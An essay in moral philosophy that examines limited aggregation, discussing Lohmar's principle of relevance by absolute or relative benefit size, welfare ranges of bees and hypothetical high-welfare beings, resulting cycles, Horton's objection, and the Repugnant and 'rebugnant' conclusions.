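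### Whether possible people have claims

The New Yorkers, the Texans and Arthur's 100 million citizens already exist, and each of them could die. Extinction would also stop future lives from starting. Lohmar's phrase "much better future lives" fits the case of a permanent dictatorship well, since that would make future lives worse, but it fits extinction badly, because there would be no future lives.

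Curran says that someone has a complaint if their wellbeing would be higher or lower under one of the available options. A person who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare, unless we count non-existence as zero. Curran sets this issue aside by assuming that future people have ordinary claims. She argues that even then their claims would be very weak, because we have so little control over the distant future. Her argument can therefore succeed without settling whether possible people have claims, though Lohmar's reply to it has to settle that question.

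Suppose first that merely possible people have no claims. Francis's view makes the claims of the 8 billion people alive now relevant, but merely possible people still have no claims to count. So in the earlier choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, we should save the 1,000.

Preventing a permanent dictatorship would also be hard to justify, because it would change who is born, and the people who would have lived in freedom would have no claim to exist. An ex post theorist could avoid this problem by giving a claim to "the worst-off person" in a future population, whoever that is. Steuwer has described a method of this kind. The worst-off person would be better off without the dictatorship, even if a different person is worst off in each future. But the method gives nobody a claim against extinction, which leaves nobody to be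 the worst off. It would also be rejected by Francis, who thinks claims belong to particular individuals and should match the risks those individuals see themselves as facing.

Now suppose that possible people do have claims to exist, that 10³⁰ different people could be born, and that a trillion of them will be if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million then gives each possible person an extra one-in-10²⁶ chance of existing. On the ordinary ex ante view, this is far too little to matter, as Fischer says. But on Francis's view, if missing out on a good life counts as a large loss, the claims stay relevant and add up to 10,000 lives, the same number that totalism counts.

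This answer also implies that if a possible person's claim to a good life is as strong as an existing person's claim to keep one, we should create two happy people rather than save one person from dying, which few people would accept. We could say that claims to be created count for only a tenth as much, which would still favour cutting the risk over saving the 1,000. But a claim that weak may be irrelevant when someone's life is at stake, in which case adding more possible people would make no difference.

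We might also have reason to create happy people even though they have no claim to be created. This would fit Lohmar's intuition about creating a happy person, which doesn't depend on such a claim. But limited aggregation is usually a view about competing claims, and it doesn't specify how to weigh such a reason against the claims of ten patients.

Frick's appeal to wellbeing has the same difficulty. The philosopher Seth Lazar has pointed out that if reasons to improve wellbeing simply add up, then relieving enough headaches will outweigh saving a life after all. To defend reducing existential risk by appealing to reasons to create good lives, Lohmar would have to explain why those reasons add up when reasons to relieve headaches don't.

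## When many small benefits outweigh a human life

Lohmar's 2025 article gives an account of when small benefits add up, though it compares humans with other animals rather than present people with future ones. Lohmar asks whether we ought ever to let a human die in order to give some benefit to each of some number of animals of a low-welfare species.

A species' welfare range is the difference between the highest and lowest lifetime wellbeing that its members can realistically have. A low-welfare species has a range several orders of magnitude smaller than ours, for example, less than 0.1% of it. Insects and other invertebrates are likely examples, if they have any welfare at all, and many fish, birds, reptiles and small mammals may be too. Their ranges may be smaller because they live much shorter lives, feel less intensely or lack access to goods such as scientific understanding. Only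 realistic possibilities count, so imagining a machine that could keep mice in bliss for centuries doesn't give them a larger range.

Farms hold enormous numbers of fish, shrimp and insects, and we can probably help far more of them than humans. So if benefits to them can outweigh a human life in principle, they may sometimes do so in practice, and a donor might have to help salmon before people at risk from tropical diseases. Lohmar finds this hard to accept, but warns that our resistance might come from self-interest or from our inability to grasp how many small animals there are.

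### A being far better off than we are

There is a simple argument for always putting the human first. No individual can gain more than its welfare range allows, so the most we could do for a bee is tiny compared with saving a human life. If no number of tiny benefits can outweigh one far larger than each of them, then helping any number of bees cannot outweigh saving a human life.

Lohmar calls the crucial premise Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits. It explains why we should save a life rather than relieve any number of headaches, but it allows many cases of paralysis to outweigh a death, since paralysis isn't tiny by comparison. Some versions of limited aggregation, such as the one Voorhoeve (2014) defends in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, also give extra weight to people who are badly off. That doesn't obviously help the bees, because if low welfare were enough to make a tiny benefit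 relevant, headaches could outweigh a life whenever the people who had them were miserable enough.

To test the premise, Lohmar imagines a species whose welfare range is so large that ours is tiny in comparison. Its members might live far longer than we do or experience everything far more intensely. Suppose saving one of them would do a million times as much good as the largest possible benefit to a human. With the same resources, we could instead give that largest benefit to a billion humans, which would do a thousand times as much good in total as saving the one. Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits implies that we should still save the one, however many humans we added, which seems clearly wrong.

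The example resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more wellbeing out of every resource than we do that utilitarians would have to give it everything. But Lohmar's argument relies on a much weaker claim than the usual reaction to Nozick's monster does, namely that some number of humans could outweigh one of these beings. That claim is compatible with one such being mattering more than a million humans, and even with each unit of its wellbeing mattering more than a unit of ours.

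Lohmar finds it suspiciously convenient to claim that saving a human life is a large benefit in absolute terms, while anything we can do for a bee is small. Members of the high-welfare species would presumably count every benefit a human can have as small, and we have no good reason to think that our line between large and small benefits is the right one.

I think a better reply is that it is hard to imagine a life a million times better than a good human life.

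Most of us probably picture something more like a long and happy human life, which a billion humans obviously outweigh. Lohmar similarly warns about our intuitions when the number of small animals is too large to grasp. Still, a defender of the premise has to say that a billion human lives count for nothing here, which remains hard to believe even allowing for our failure of imagination.

### Fairness and empathy

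Lohmar's argument from fairness starts from the observation that we would rarely help small animals if human lives always came first. Anyone with money to spare can save human lives by giving it to an effective charity, so on this view we should never spend it on low-welfare species, however much good it would do them. Even spending a minute helping a bee out of a room would be suspect, because enough saved minutes could be used to help a human. Lohmar calls this an extreme form of discrimination and compares it to saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare.

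The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most disabled people's lives are far from tiny compared with other human lives, so someone who looks only at the absolute size of benefits can explain why it would be wrong to ignore disabled people. We could also sometimes help small animals, by setting aside a small share of our resources for them, without accepting that benefits to them ever outweigh a human life. But Lohmar is right that the headaches case is different. We don't discriminate against people with headaches when we save someone's life instead, and it would be unfair to the dying person not to.

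In the argument from empathy, we consider the animal's point of view, or the point of view that would be fitting for it if it could reflect on its life. A bee's greatest joy may be faint by our standards, but it is still a high point in the bee's life, and that life, however short, is all the bee has. Lohmar thinks it would be arrogant to treat such goods as irrelevant whenever our own largest goods are at stake. The argument makes it harder to put the loss of a bee's life in the same category as a headache, though it doesn't show that a bee's life matters as much as ours.

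### Absolute or relative size

Both arguments suggest that we should look at how large a benefit is for the individual who receives it. In the 2024 prize essay, Lohmar rejects comparing benefits by absolute size and tentatively recommends comparing them by relative size, perhaps along with other things. In the 2025 article, Lohmar identifies a serious problem with relying on relative size alone. Suppose that relieving a human headache does as much good as saving a bee's life. The headache is trivial relative to what a human can have, while the bee stands to lose nearly everything. If only relative size mattered, we would have to save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache.

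Lohmar's solution is to count a benefit as relevant to another if and only if its absolute size *or* its relative size is sufficiently large compared with that of the other benefit. The numbers below are invented and based on a welfare range of 100 for humans, 0.05 for bees and 100 million for the high-welfare species, and on a worse headache than in the earlier examples.

| Benefit | Absolute size | Share of the recipient's welfare range |
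|---|---|---|
| Saving a high-welfare being | 80 million | 80% |
| Saving a human | 80 | 80% |
| Saving a bee | 0.04 | 80% |
| Relieving a human headache | 0.04 | 0.04% |

Comparing both absolute and relative size gives the four verdicts Lohmar wants. Headaches are irrelevant to a human life because they are 2,000 times smaller on both measures. They are relevant to a bee's life because it is no larger than a headache in absolute terms. Bees' lives are relevant to a human life because their relative size is the same, and human lives are relevant to the life of a high-welfare being for the same reason.

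Lohmar considers measuring a benefit against either the individual's own welfare range or their actual welfare, and leaves the choice open. He rejects the species' welfare range because some individuals, such as people with certain incurable diseases, can't achieve what is normal for their species. The two remaining measures give different results for people who could have had good lives but happen to have very bad ones. If someone's lifetime welfare is only 0.05, relieving a headache worth 0.04 is a large share of it, and on the actual-welfare version, relieving enough such headaches would outweigh a life. That version also makes no obvious sense when someone's welfare is zero or negative, because it requires taking a share of that welfare.

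### The principle leads to a cycle

Lohmar's principle tells us which benefits are relevant but not how to weigh them. The natural assumption is that we add up the relevant ones and choose the larger total. In that case:

- 2,500 bees' lives (100) outweigh one human life (80).
- 3,000 relieved headaches (120) outweigh those 2,500 bees' lives (100).
- One human life outweighs the 3,000 headaches, or any other number of them, because headaches are irrelevant to it.

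Whichever option we choose, there is another we should prefer. This is a familiar problem for limited aggregation, though Lohmar doesn't discuss it. Wu's example verdicts in *Aggregation and Reductio* are that we should save 20 arms rather than one life and 400 fingers rather than 20 arms, but one life rather than any number of fingers. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that this kind of cycle causes two problems for Voorhoeve's theory and that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve them fails.

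In Wu's example the benefits get smaller at each step. In Lohmar's case, saving a bee and relieving a headache do the same amount of good, yet only the bee counts against a human life, and a person with a headache could fairly ask why. Lohmar can answer that the bee would lose almost everything it could ever have, but then the limits on aggregation no longer depend only on how much each individual stands to lose.

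One reply to the cycle is that relevance depends on which options we have. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and adds up those that are strong enough to be relevant. If we could save the human, save the bees or relieve the headaches, the headaches would drop out because they would be competing with a human life. The bees would then win by 100 to 80. There is no cycle within this choice, and the three pairwise verdicts don't have to form a ranking from best to worst.

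The drawback is that an option we don't take can change what we should do. We should relieve the headaches if the human is beyond help, but save the bees if we could save the human, even though the human dies in both cases. Limited aggregationists sometimes say that letting headaches count would be disrespectful to a dying person, but this is a strange reason to give when we would let that person die to save bees.

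### Horton's case for adding everything up

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, thinks that problems of this kind are fatal to limited aggregation and that we should accept full aggregation. As Wu reconstructs one of the arguments, you may cure a stranger's headache even if doing so carries a minute risk of killing someone else. People take a similar risk whenever they drive out to buy aspirin for a friend. Suppose you cure so many headaches this way, one at a time, that the risks add up to the certain death of one random person. Each cure was permissible, but limited aggregation forbids you to cure all the headaches at once at the cost of a life, although the result would be the same.

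Wu shows that the conflict doesn't depend on risk, as the bees can illustrate. Suppose that on Monday you can save either a human or a colony of 2,500 bees, and on Tuesday you can either save a different colony of 2,500 bees or relieve 3,000 headaches. If you consider each day separately, you should save the bees on Monday and relieve the headaches on Tuesday. Doing the opposite on both days would save a human and a colony. Both plans save one colony, so they differ only in whether you save a human life or relieve 3,000 headaches, and Lohmar's principle favours saving the life.

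Wu answers that choices can each be right on their own without being right together. It seems you ought to bear one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, however much you have already suffered. Yet morality doesn't seem to require you to give up decades of your life in this way. If that is correct, the principles Horton relies on fail even for people who have no view about headaches. But the pain example involves a limit on what morality can demand of you, and no similar limit explains why two days of helping strangers should be judged differently from one.

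Hart explains this more directly in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. The best football team isn't always the one with the best player in each position, because players affect how well others play. Similarly, a claim against death can change whether smaller claims count, so we shouldn't expect the verdict on a combined choice to follow from the verdicts on its parts.

Hart does think that Horton rules out some versions of limited aggregation. If a hospital can treat either a dying patient in one ward or 1,000 people in another who will each lose a finger, it should treat the dying patient. A hundred people facing paraplegia might then join the dying patient's ward, while five people facing the loss of a limb join the other. On some views, we should weigh the five limbs against the death and the fingers against the paraplegia, and the hospital should now switch wards. That is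 absurd, since the dying patient's ward has gained more people with more to lose. Lohmar compares benefits two at a time and doesn't say how to handle mixed groups, so the principle needs a further rule to avoid this result.

Lohmar's main conclusion would hold even if Horton were right. On full aggregation, 2,001 bees' lives outweigh a human life, and so do 2,001 headaches of the size assumed here. But Lohmar would have to give up the intuition about headaches, which he wanted to keep.

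### Creating lives that are barely worth living

Lohmar applies the principle only to benefits for individuals who already exist. The inference that follows depends on counting being created as a benefit to the person created, which many philosophers reject.

In the earlier choice between a million people at level 80 and a billion people at level 0.1, each of the billion lives has 1/800 of the welfare of each of the million. If we measure a life's welfare against a human welfare range of 100, that ratio stays the same, so the lives at level 0.1 are irrelevant, and we should create the million people however many others we could create instead. If we measure it against the person's actual welfare, every life scores 100%, so the billion lives count, and their total welfare is larger. Whether the principle resists this version of the Repugnant Conclusion therefore depends on which measure we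 use, and Lohmar leaves that choice open.

In a footnote, Lohmar says that "actual welfare" could mean the welfare someone has if they receive the benefit or the welfare they have if they don't, and that the difference doesn't affect the article's argument. It does affect the argument here, because a person we don't create has no welfare to measure anything against.

The empathy argument may make it harder to choose the welfare range. People whose lives are barely worth living also have nothing but those lives, and it seems just as arrogant to call their lives irrelevant. Lohmar could reply that a bee at level 0.04 is doing about as well as a bee can, while a human at level 0.1 is missing almost everything that makes a human life good. That is a reason to think the human is unfortunate, but it is less clearly a reason to give the human's life no weight.

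Even the welfare-range version of the principle leads to another cycle when used to resist Parfit's result. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, describes the usual route to that result. We start with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each, move to two million people with 999,999 each, then to four million with 999,998, and so on until each person has one unit. Each life is relevant to the slightly better one before it, so the principle ranks each population above the previous one. But it also ranks the first population above the last.

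Cycles are especially a problem for claims about which population is *better*, because most philosophers think that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. In *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, O'Brien (2024) separates the question of how populations rank from whether we have reason to bring the larger one about. Lohmar's principle concerns what we ought to do, so it could at most help with the second question.

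### Vast numbers of small animals

The Repugnant Conclusion can also be reached with animals instead of humans who live drab lives. O'Brien starts with a million happy humans and moves to two million chimpanzees who are each more than half as happy, then to four million dogs, and eventually to trillions of barely sentient oysters. Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" is that utilitarians should prefer creating a huge population of insects to creating a small population of humans if the insects would have more pleasure in total, other things being equal. Sebo accepts this in theory and thinks accepting it is better than giving up the parts of utilitarianism that lead to it.

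If the welfare-range version of Lohmar's principle is extended to creating lives, whether insect lives are relevant depends on how well the insects live by their own standards. Bees at level 0.04 have 80% of the welfare a bee can have, so their lives are relevant, and just over 2 billion of them would outweigh a million humans at level 80. Bees whose lives were barely worth living even by bee standards would not count. The principle would therefore block Parfit's drab human world and O'Brien's world of barely happy oysters, but not a world full of thriving insects. It would do little to satisfy anyone who dislikes the rebugnant conclusion because it replaces humans with insects.

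A related choice between absolute and relative standards arises for critical-level views, which are another attempt to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On these views, adding a life improves a population only if its welfare is above some threshold. Williamson argues in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism* (2021) that this causes problems whether the threshold is the same for all species or different for each. With a single threshold of 10, for example, adding even the happiest bee could never improve the world. With a threshold at 10% of each species' range, adding a bee at welfare level 0.04 would improve the world, but adding a human at level 5 would not.

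In practice, Sebo doubts that we should breed insects any time soon. Insects tend to have huge numbers of young, most of which die early, so it would be hard to make their lives good on balance. He adds that the far future may contain many good lives of any kind only if humanity survives, but admits that this second reply only replaces a surprising conclusion about the present with a surprising one about the future. O'Brien finds practical considerations less reassuring. The Earth may be unable to support a trillion humans, but small animals need far fewer resources, so a world with huge numbers of them is much closer to being feasible.

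The principle's implications for farm reforms that change which animals are born also depend on whether existence is a benefit. If it is, we can apply the principle by treating such a reform as a conflict between two groups of possible animals, and it favors the better-off group if the numbers are equal. If it isn't, no animal gains from the reform, so there are no benefits to weigh.

Lohmar writes in a footnote that sentient AI systems could one day be a high-welfare species. He thinks this idea is too unusual to affect most people's intuitions about the imaginary species, so we have almost no self-interest in believing that humans could outweigh its members. That becomes less true as people start to take sentient AI seriously. The principle would give humans some protection against such beings, since our lives would remain relevant to theirs. But on the numbers used here, if we add up relevant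 benefits, it would take more than a million human lives to outweigh one of theirs.
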